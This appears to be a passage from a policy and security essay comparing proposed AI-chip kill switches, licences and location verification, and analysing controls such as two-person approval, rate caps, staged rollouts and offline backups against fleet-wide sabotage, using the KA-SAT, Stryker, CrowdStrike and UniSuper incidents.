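The intruders at KA-SAT and Stryker misused management powers that the owners had for routine work. Some researchers and policymakers want AI chips to include a mechanism designed to stop them remotely, controlled by a government or the manufacturer instead of the owner. Others only want chips to report their location. These proposals carry very different risks, though people often call all of them "kill switches".

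### Smuggled chips and dangerous models

One aim is to enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of its most powerful AI chips to China, but a smuggler can buy them legally in one country and ship them on to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing its chips are being smuggled into China, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Smuggling would be much less profitable if the chips stopped working when they arrived.

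The other aim is to halt dangerous use. A government might learn that a company abroad is training a model to design weapons, or has lost control of one, but it could not send its own police to the data centre. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024) proposes that chips work only with an up-to-date licence from a regulator, partly to prevent unregulated training of dangerous models.

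### When each design stops a chip

*Location verification* reports where a chip is but does not disable it. In one version, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. If the reply takes two milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres, because nothing is faster than light, so the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer, unless they have copied the key to another machine.

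Real networks are slower than light, which makes the estimate less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not always which side of a border it is on.

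The other designs can all stop a chip, under different conditions.

| Design | When the chip stops | If someone blocks its connection | If an intruder takes over the controlling system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Never | It can't prove where it is | The intruder can read or falsify location records |
| Geofence | When it appears to be outside a permitted area | It may stop, depending on the design | The intruder may be able to stop chips by faking their location |
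| Shut-off command | When it receives a valid command | It keeps working | The intruder can stop every connected chip at once |
| Expiring licence | When its licence runs out | It stops at expiry unless the licence can arrive another way | The intruder can license smuggled chips, or withhold licences until chips stop |

A shut-off command works poorly against smugglers, who can keep the chips off the internet. An expiring licence solves this problem because a chip stops working unless somebody renews its licence. But an honest customer's chip also stops if renewal fails, so an attacker could cause an outage by blocking renewals, without forging a command.

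Suppose 100,000 chips each need a new licence every 30 days. If the renewal dates are evenly spread, about 3,300 chips stop on each day that renewals fail. If every licence expires on the first of the month, one badly timed failure stops all 100,000. Customers who renew ten days early would lose no chips during the first ten days of a failure, but a longer margin gives a smuggler more time to use a stolen chip.

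KA-SAT's attackers flooded the servers that modems had to contact before rejoining the network, and a licensing server would be an obvious target for the same attack. A flood of traffic would be only a nuisance if an administrator could deliver the licence as a file. Wiping the regulator's signing system would be much worse, because nobody could issue a licence until the regulator had restored the system.

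### Nvidia's case against a built-in shut-off

Nvidia set out its objections in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that a Chinese regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips. Nvidia therefore had an interest in protecting its sales in China as well as in persuading Washington, though this doesn't make its argument wrong.

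Reber notes that many systems depend on GPUs, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so a shut-off could hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. The proposals mostly concern data-centre chips, so a scanner with its own GPU would probably be exempt. But hospitals also rent computing from data centres, and whoever controlled the shut-off might not know which chips the hospitals were using. Similarly, Viasat did not know that a large wind farm depended on KA-SAT until the farm lost its connection.

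Reber's next premise is that any built-in remote control is a vulnerability, "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He does not distinguish secret controls from public ones. He says there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, which is fair, but a shut-off ordered by Congress would not be secret. Making it public would not make it safe, though. Viasat's engineers knew that they could run commands on modems, and the intruder still used that ability in the attack.

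Reber's strongest premise is that a shut-off creates a single point of failure. Good security uses several layers so that no one flaw can bring down a system, but with a universal shut-off, one mistake or stolen key could. The KA-SAT attack supports this premise, because customers lost their modems without any security failure of their own.

His historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US government introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence undermined users' confidence. Clipper is a useful warning about official access, but it was meant to let the government read messages, not turn off machines. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users evade the government's access, so it is better evidence that such controls may not work than that criminals will take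 them over.

Reber also rejects the comparison with features such as remote wipe on a phone, because those are optional software that the user controls. Seven months later, an intruder used Stryker's own device management service to wipe the company's laptops and phones. This weakens Reber's argument, because it shows that an optional feature under the customer's control can still do fleet-wide damage. Reber is right, though, that an owner can remove software but not a circuit built into a chip.

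His argument is persuasive against a command that anyone with a single key can send to every chip. It is less persuasive against a licence that several organisations issue, and it gives little reason to oppose location reports.

### Would the proposed safeguards have stopped the KA-SAT attackers?

Researchers who favour these controls, which they call *hardware-enabled mechanisms*, dispute that the controls must be backdoors. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers argue that on-chip governance requires neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors. The main proposed safeguards are strong authentication, several independent key holders, narrow functions and open review.

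With strong authentication, a chip would obey only commands signed with a particular key, which its holder could keep on a device disconnected from any network. If KA-SAT had worked this way, an intruder who had reached only the management server could not have signed commands. But if staff kept the key on a connected server so they could act quickly, an intruder who took over that server could sign commands too, and authentication would help no more than it does against a stolen account.

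Requiring several organisations to sign each command is the safeguard that best addresses the KA-SAT attack, in which the intruder had to breach only one company's systems. If a command had needed signatures from three of five separate organisations, the intruder would have had to break into three of them or deceive their staff. The organisations' checks would not be independent if their officials all relied on the same false report.

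Requiring several key holders to sign suits a shut-off command better than a licence. If *k* of *n* holders must sign, an intruder needs *k* keys to forge a signature and must disable *n* − *k* + 1 holders to block one. Under a three-of-five rule, both numbers are three. Under a four-of-five rule, forging takes four keys, but disabling two holders is enough to block a signature. Blocking a shut-off command leaves customers' chips running, whereas blocking licence renewals eventually stops them. A regulator that made licences very hard to forge could therefore make an outage easier to cause.

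A narrow remote-disable function could only stop or slow a chip. If KA-SAT's modems had accepted only such commands, the attackers could not have run AcidRain on them. The attackers could still have disconnected customers, but Viasat might have reconnected those customers the same day without replacing any modems, if the modems still accepted a restart command. Limiting the function in this way would give less protection to a hospital that needed its computers while they were off.

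*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls for a fully open-source system, which would let outsiders review the design before anyone depends on it. Reviewers might well have objected to the KA-SAT modem's function for installing unsigned programs, which Santamarta made public only after the attack. They would have been less likely to find the misconfigured VPN in Turin. That was a fault in how one company ran its network, and a published design doesn't show whether its operators follow it.

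Together, these safeguards would have made the KA-SAT attack far harder. They would also slow an emergency shut-off, which is a problem if the purpose is to halt a dangerous model within minutes.

### The Chip Security Act

The main US bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking but not a remote shut-off. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. The original text (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips. A House committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, an unofficial copy of the congressional record.

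In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version for the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would give the department a year to require a reliable way to check whether exported chips had gone to a forbidden destination. Acceptable methods would include inspections, sworn statements from trusted companies and the timed signals described above. If a check failed, the department could require a report after allowing reasonable time for a repair, but the chip would keep working.

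The amendment states that it does not direct the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also does not require physical hardware changes for location checks, and it excludes chips that are in the United States or are not designed or marketed for data centres.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, said of the March version that this kind of clause ensures the mechanisms do not affect chips' functionality. That claim is stronger than the June wording, which would neither require a kill switch nor expressly forbid one. Within two years, the department would also have to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, and it could later require "enhanced" mechanisms, which might include expiring licences. The study would have to consider whether each method introduced new vulnerabilities,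 and officials would have to give priority to reducing cybersecurity risks. The bill therefore leaves a little room for remote disabling, but these provisions do not show a plan to require it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected even to tracking, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's later actions suggest that he was right about at least some form of tracking.

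By July the bill was due to go into a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reprinted by Sen. Jim Banks' office. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defence bill. As of 4 December the Chip Security Act was not yet law, and its final wording could differ from Huizenga's amendment.

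A rule already in force uses "licence" in a different sense, to mean legal permission. Since 19 November, overseas data centres that supply more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies have needed a US licence, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. A company that operates without a licence may face penalties, but its chips will keep working.

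### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring fleets of GPUs. It said the software could read data but not change how a chip worked. The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. According to Nvidia, a small program on each server sends readings to its cloud service, which can also check daily whether a GPU's firmware is genuine. The firmware check works on the two newest generations of chips but not on the older Hopper generation.

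On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require GPU cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service, but it has not given a start date. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. The service estimates their locations partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

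For these providers, the software is no longer optional, which weakens Reber's distinction between features customers choose and controls others impose. The software still has no shut-off, so an intruder in Nvidia's cloud service could learn where many chips are and how busy they are, but could not use it to stop them if the service works as Nvidia describes. The Commerce Department would hold similar information if it used the power in Huizenga's amendment to record the location and user of every exported chip.

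The program on each server deserves more attention than the location data. Nvidia wrote it to be read-only, but a tampered update could change that. Nvidia publishes the source code, and customers install the program with their usual software tools, so a careful provider can inspect an update before installing it. A provider that installs every update automatically depends on Nvidia's release process, much as KA-SAT's customers depended on Viasat's management servers.

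### Which proposals would create a fleet-wide command

A universal shut-off command would reach every chip in the fleet. If Nvidia added one to Fleet Intelligence, it could affect more than twice as many devices as the KA-SAT attackers wiped, even before the new requirement takes effect. A geofence could have similar reach if an intruder could falsify the list of permitted places for every chip at once.

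With expiring licences, blocking renewals could disable as many chips as a shut-off command, but more slowly. Engineers could notice that renewals were failing and fix the problem before most chips stopped. Allowing the system to cancel licences early would remove this delay, because cancellation would work as a shut-off command. Legislators who want the safer design would have to explicitly prohibit early cancellation and accept that a stolen chip might run for weeks.

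Such a control might not need new chips. Petrie argued in 2024 that a firmware update could add licensing to existing chips within about a year, and that public documents suggested Nvidia's H100 already had the necessary security features. Nvidia's promise that its chips contain no kill switch therefore applies only to their current firmware. A future update could add one, and the safeguards against that are Nvidia's control of its signing keys and chip owners' freedom to refuse the update.

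## Controls that limit what a stolen administrator account can do

Some safeguards that researchers propose for chips with a remote shut-off, such as requiring several key holders to agree, could also protect the control planes that companies already run. Companies can make administrator accounts harder to steal, but no login system stops every intruder. Other controls limit how many machines an intruder can reach with a stolen account, how quickly the intruder can damage them and how long the owner takes to recover.

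### Logins that a fake website can't copy

On 18 March 2026, a week after the attack on Stryker, CISA (2026) urged organisations to tighten security on their device management services, partly by adopting phishing-resistant logins. Many companies ask employees for a password and a six-digit code from a phone. A thief can trick an employee into typing both into a fake page, then use them on the real one within seconds. A phishing-resistant method usually uses a physical key or a phone that responds only to the genuine website, so the employee has no code to give away.

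This might have kept out the intruders at KA-SAT and Stryker, though nobody has publicly explained how they got working accounts. It would not have protected a software credential like the one for Hugging Face's connector, or a BMC with a flaw that lets attackers bypass the login.

Lightman and colleagues suggest that satellite operators also consider the circumstances of a login, such as where the person is, whether they normally work at that hour and whether the task is usual for them. They advise operators to allow remote access only to some staff, and only from machines the operator controls. Operators can also grant powers for a limited time. If an engineer's account can update modems only during a two-hour slot booked in advance, it is much less useful to a thief outside that slot.

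### Fewer machines behind each credential

Suppose a company has 100,000 servers in 20 clusters of equal size. If one administrator credential works everywhere, a thief who steals it can reach all 100,000 servers. If each cluster has its own credential, a thief who steals one can reach only 5,000. But if an engineer keeps all 20 credentials in one password store, a thief who gets into it can again reach every server.

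Networks should also be divided, since an intruder may find a flaw that lets them in without the credential. Lightman and colleagues recommend dividing access by network, user, device and application to contain a break-in and prevent lateral movement. For an AI company, this could mean that one cluster's management network accepts no connections from another cluster, even when the same team runs both.

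CISA recommends similar limits within a single management service. Intune lets a company restrict what each administrator can do and to which devices, so a company could allow its Irish help desk to erase only laptops in Ireland. These limits help if an intruder steals a help-desk account, but they help much less if the stolen account has the most powerful administrator role, because its holder can usually change them. The intruder at Stryker reportedly had that role.

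Nanos and colleagues call a cloud design bad if one mistake, such as a missed update, can immediately expose another customer's data or machines. A company can test each of its own credentials similarly, by assuming that a thief has a copy and counting the machines the thief could damage.

Staff have to issue and replace more credentials when each one is separate. If a company buys a tool to avoid this work, the tool can reintroduce a shared credential, as Hugging Face's connector did.

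### Approval by a second person

CISA also advised companies to require a second administrator's approval for sensitive actions, including wiping devices, running scripts and changing administrators' permissions. When one administrator orders a wipe, the management service holds the order until another approves it, so a thief with only one account could request 80,000 wipes but not carry them out.

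CISA's alert refers to a second administrative account, which may not belong to a second person. An intruder who can create administrator accounts, as the one at Stryker reportedly did, may be able to approve their own requests. The company therefore also has to protect the list of approvers, including in the separate service that manages logins.

An administrator who approves 40 wipes of lost laptops every week will probably stop reading the requests. The company could require approval only for orders covering more than 50 devices, but an intruder could then send thousands of orders for one device each, so the threshold has to apply to the total number of devices across all orders in a given period.

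*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies require two people to approve certain commands. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND, a research organisation, set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A company at SL5 should plausibly be able to withstand a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state hackers. The standard lets each company decide which commands need two people, but it emphasises operations on a protected model's weights or the keys that protect them. At least one of the two people approving an operation on the weights must hold the highest level of vetting.

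The suggested control is either an approval process in software or a cryptographic key split between two people. An intruder who controls the management server may be able to make it skip the approval process, as the KA-SAT attackers may have skipped the usual release procedure for modem software. A split key prevents this, as long as the receiving machines check every command for a valid signature.

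Two-person approval takes time, especially at night. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce NIST's warning, from its general security catalogue, that organisations should consider the risk of this delay when safety requires an immediate response. In the same catalogue, NIST suggests rotating the people involved, so that the same two don't always approve each other's commands.

### A cap on machines per hour

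Suppose a control plane limits commands that could disable a machine to *r* machines an hour, and staff stop an intruder after *t* hours. In a fleet of *N* machines, the intruder can disable at most *r* × *t* machines, or *N* if that is smaller.

If a fleet has 100,000 machines and no more than 500 can be disabled an hour, an intruder stopped after three hours could disable at most 1,500, or 1.5% of the fleet. Without the cap, an intruder working at the rate reported for Stryker, about 440 devices a minute, would disable about 79,000 in the same time.

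The three hours start with the first harmful command and include the time staff take to notice, decide what to do and cut off access. If an attack starts on a Friday evening and staff need 60 hours to stop it, the same cap allows a loss of 30,000 machines. A cap therefore works best with an alarm that wakes somebody when commands reach the limit.

A cap only helps if the stolen account cannot raise it, so the company has to enforce it on a separate system with different administrators, or on the machines that receive the commands. At KA-SAT, a cap in the main management software might have achieved little, because the intruder reached the file server that could send software to modems. A cap enforced at the gateways might have worked if the intruder could not also change the gateways' settings.

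The cap must also cover more than erase commands. The KA-SAT attackers used an ordinary management command to start their own program, so a limit on factory resets would not have applied to it. The company needs one total for the whole fleet, because if each account has its own allowance of 500 machines an hour, an intruder who creates ten accounts can reach 5,000.

A patient intruder could stay within the limit of 500 machines an hour and still install a hidden program on 84,000 machines in a week, with every copy set to erase its machine at the same moment. The limit would only slow the installation, so staff would have to find the program during that week to prevent the erasure.

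The cap also slows honest administrators. At 500 machines an hour, an urgent security patch takes 200 hours, or more than eight days, to reach all 100,000. The table shows how different caps change both results.

| Cap on machines per hour | Most machines lost in three hours | Time to patch all 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,500 | 200 hours |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50 hours |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 hours |

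The largest share of the fleet that an intruder can disable equals the time needed to stop them divided by the time needed to patch every machine. In the first row, that is 3 divided by 200, or 1.5%. Raising the cap speeds up patching and an attack by the same factor, so staff have to stop intruders faster to improve the tradeoff. If they need only half an hour, a cap of 3,000 machines an hour still limits the loss to 1,500 machines, and a patch reaches the whole fleet in about 33 hours.

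Companies can make caps less disruptive by setting different ones for different commands. Administrators rarely need to erase 500 servers in an hour, so the cap on erasing can be low, while the cap on signed updates from a manufacturer can be higher. Companies might also give two people the power to lift a cap in an emergency. Lightman and colleagues accept that satellite operators may have to bypass normal access controls in an emergency, and advise them to define emergency access in advance. But an intruder could fake an emergency, so the people who lift the cap need their own way to check that it is real.

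Thiergart and colleagues propose a similar limit to prevent theft. Hardware would restrict how fast data can leave the machines that hold a protected model, so that stealing its weights would take too long to be practical even if nobody noticed. They don't specify the speed, but at one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy. A thief with an administrator's password should not be able to raise a limit built into hardware, and a cap on destructive commands needs the same protection. The draft standard proposes a cap only for outgoing data, not for incoming commands.

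### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on customers' computers and receives frequent updates over the internet. On 19 July 2024, one of those updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines around the world, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The crash was an accident, but it shows what can happen when one organisation can change millions of machines at once.

The update contained new rules for detecting attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one rule required the software to check 21 values, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had missed the problem partly because their rules accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never tried to read it.

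CrowdStrike already released new versions of the software itself in stages, starting with its own staff and early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the faulty update was a different type, designed to respond to new threats "at operational speed", and CrowdStrike did not release it in stages (CrowdStrike, 2024).

The company concluded that it should have released the update in stages. It now sends each update of this kind to a small test group and then to progressively larger ones, pausing after each step to check for crashes and other problems. Customers also have more control over when and where they receive these updates. Because of the pauses, some customers wait longer for protection against a new attack. With three groups and 12 hours between them, the last group would get the update a day after the first.

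If CrowdStrike had staged its update and the first group had contained 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would still have failed, roughly twice the number of modems wiped at KA-SAT, but the other 8.4 million could have kept running. This is strong evidence that staging protects against mistakes, since a crash is obvious and CrowdStrike could have stopped after the first group.

A staged rollout is less reliable at catching intruders' programs than at catching accidental faults, because an attacker can write a program that behaves well until it has reached the last group, and an attacker who controls the release system may be able to skip the stages. Customers' own settings are a better barrier if the customers' machines enforce them, since an intruder on the supplier's servers might be able to override settings enforced there.

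CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update, but some machines kept crashing before they could download the correction. The *CrowdStrike BSOD Workground Guide* (2024) told customers how to start these machines in a limited mode and repair them by hand, which might also require the key to an encrypted disk. Viasat had a similar problem with modems that could no longer connect to receive a repair. CrowdStrike's customers recovered faster, and by 29 July about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were online, a shortfall close to normal weekly variation.

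### Copies that survive the account

In May 2024 Google Cloud's systems deleted a private cloud, a set of computing resources reserved for one customer, that belonged to the Australian pension fund UniSuper. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), its staff had mistakenly left a field blank when they set up the private cloud in early 2023, so the system gave it a one-year term and deleted it when the term ended. Google warns customers before it carries out a deletion they have requested, but UniSuper got no warning because it had not requested this one.

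UniSuper's online services were down for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*. The fund had kept a duplicate of its systems for this kind of trouble. A joint statement by the two companies, quoted in iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted*, said the duplicate was in a second "geography" and was deleted too. Google's later account instead describes one private cloud spread across two zones of a single region. In either case, the duplicate was part of the same subscription, so one deletion removed both copies.

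UniSuper recovered because some backups were outside the private cloud that Google deleted, but the accounts also differ on where those backups were. The joint statement credited copies held with "an additional service provider". Google said that backups in its own storage service, in the same region, had survived and were instrumental in the recovery, along with another company's backup software. There may have been two sets of copies, or "an additional service provider" may have referred to the company that supplied the software.

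The UniSuper deletion was accidental, but an intruder with full control of its Google account might have looked for the backups in Google's storage and could perhaps have deleted them too. To survive the theft of an administrator account, a company needs at least one backup that the account can't erase, either with another provider under a separate login or on media disconnected from any network.

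Google also lists "soft delete" among its safeguards, meaning that it keeps deleted data for a while so that somebody can restore it. This protects against a hasty deletion and slows honest administrators much less than a cap does. It fails if the administrator who deleted the data can also permanently erase it before that period ends.

Before UniSuper could resume normal service, the two companies had to restore its network settings, security settings and applications as well as its data. An AI company would also need an offline copy of its cluster's configuration, including the records of which machines belong on which network. Without that copy, its staff might have the model but spend days working out how to rebuild the system that runs it.

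For a model in training, the most valuable data is the latest *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the partly trained model. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), notes that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so operators need checkpoints to resume work. But those checkpoints may be on storage that anyone with an administrator account can erase.

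Suppose a company saves a checkpoint inside the cluster every hour and moves one a day to offline storage. After a wipe, it would lose up to a day of training, plus the time needed to rebuild the cluster. It should keep several older checkpoints too, because an intruder may have altered the model before anyone made the latest copy.

Each offline checkpoint is another copy of the weights that a thief could steal. Encryption reduces this risk, and Thiergart and colleagues already allow companies to move large amounts of protected data on encrypted physical media. The company then has to keep the decryption key somewhere its staff can reach after an attack but the intruder can't.

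### A second way in

Staff who are locked out of their own systems can't use backups or stop an attack. GitLab's *Incident Review* describes a milder case. GitLab, which hosts source code, depended on Google Cloud, and during a Google outage its staff couldn't open the handbook that explained whom to contact. They struggled to remember the escalation procedure and the details Google needed. Their performance measurements were also incomplete because GitLab stored them with Google.

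A printed copy of the handbook would have solved part of this. To respond to an attack, a company also needs an emergency account that doesn't depend on its normal login service, perhaps with a physical key in a safe and an alarm that goes off whenever anyone uses the account. An AI company might add a separate route to its baseboard management controllers (BMCs) and give someone on site the authority to disconnect the management network. Disconnecting it could often stop the intruder from sending new commands without interrupting running programs.

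In the worked example, the operator could lose another 500 machines for every hour that an intruder keeps administrators locked out. But the emergency account is also powerful and rarely used, so staff may not notice if somebody copies its key. They need to test the account regularly and replace the key after each use.

### Official advice to satellite operators

US agencies issued advice to satellite communications companies and their customers about a month after the KA-SAT attack, The Record reported. They warned, according to Industrial Cyber's *NIST works on applying cybersecurity framework for satellite command and control*, that an intrusion into a provider's network could put its customers at risk, as had happened at KA-SAT.

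In their December 2022 guidance for NIST, Lightman and colleagues recommend giving staff only the access they need, segmenting networks and considering multi-factor authentication. They also recommend including suppliers in recovery planning and tests where appropriate, which would have suited the KA-SAT network because Viasat owned it and Skylogic ran it.

However, this guidance excludes customers' equipment, so a satellite operator could follow all of it and still have weak protection around the server that updates modems. Lightman and colleagues say companies should assess the excluded parts separately, but the KA-SAT attackers did their damage through one of them. In its 2026 alert, CISA addresses destructive commands much more directly, telling companies to require approval before a wipe. CISA wrote the alert for services that manage office devices, but a satellite operator or an AI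 company could adopt the same rule.

### Theft and sabotage in AI guidance

RAND's 2024 report "exclusively" covers the theft, copying or imitation of model weights. RAND acknowledges that protecting a model from alteration and keeping it available are also important, but the report covers neither. Its five levels therefore measure how well a company can keep its weights secret. A company might do well on them and still let one administrator erase its whole cluster.

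There is a good case for making theft prevention the first priority, because a company can restore an erased model from a backup but can't make a thief give up every copy of a stolen one. RAND also points out that a thief can run a stolen model cheaply and without the developer's restrictions. The backup argument assumes that a usable backup exists, and it is weaker when theft is compared with secret alterations, because a company may not know it needs to restore anything.

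Many of the same controls help against both theft and sabotage, since an intruder who can't get in can't copy or erase the weights. But keeping fewer copies of the weights makes them harder to steal and also makes it harder to recover from sabotage. A company that follows only advice on secrecy may never consider this tradeoff, or may decide how many copies to keep without considering how it would recover from a wipe.

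Later proposals have a wider scope. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national programme to protect AI systems against theft, malicious modification and sabotage. This is a notable change of emphasis from RAND's 2024 report, which Nevo also led. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also name sabotage alongside theft. Besides recognising the threat, companies need to know which commands to restrict and how.

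Thiergart and colleagues go into more detail. Their stated aims include keeping models unaltered and available as well as secret, and they expect some states to want to stop rivals from developing advanced AI. But most of their specific measures for model weights guard against theft, and the physical security rules they require depend partly on whether a company is worried about sabotage. Their first draft has no section on backups or recovery. This gap may not be permanent, because the draft covers only measures that need years of preparation and relies on existing government standards for much of the rest.

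RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special facilities for running finished models, with strict partitions and links that let data travel in only one direction. Because their software is fixed, an attacker with a stolen administrator account should be able to change much less. RAND recommends these centres for uses such as national security and accepts that their limited connections and fixed software make them unsuitable for many other uses. The proposal aims to keep models secret and unaltered, a broader aim than the 2024 report's, but its main stated goals do not include staying available during an attack.

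Guo and Tomlinson say that AI data centres still lack their own established security standards. Their July 2026 draft lists sabotage by insiders and attacks through BMCs among the threats, and it recommends final human approval for "critical actions". But their example is releasing a model to users, and they discuss checkpoints mainly as a way to recover from hardware and software faults. Public comments on the draft closed on 25 September. NIST could make the final version more useful against a KA-SAT-style attack by requiring approval for mass erasure and advising operators to keep checkpoints where a cluster administrator can't delete them.
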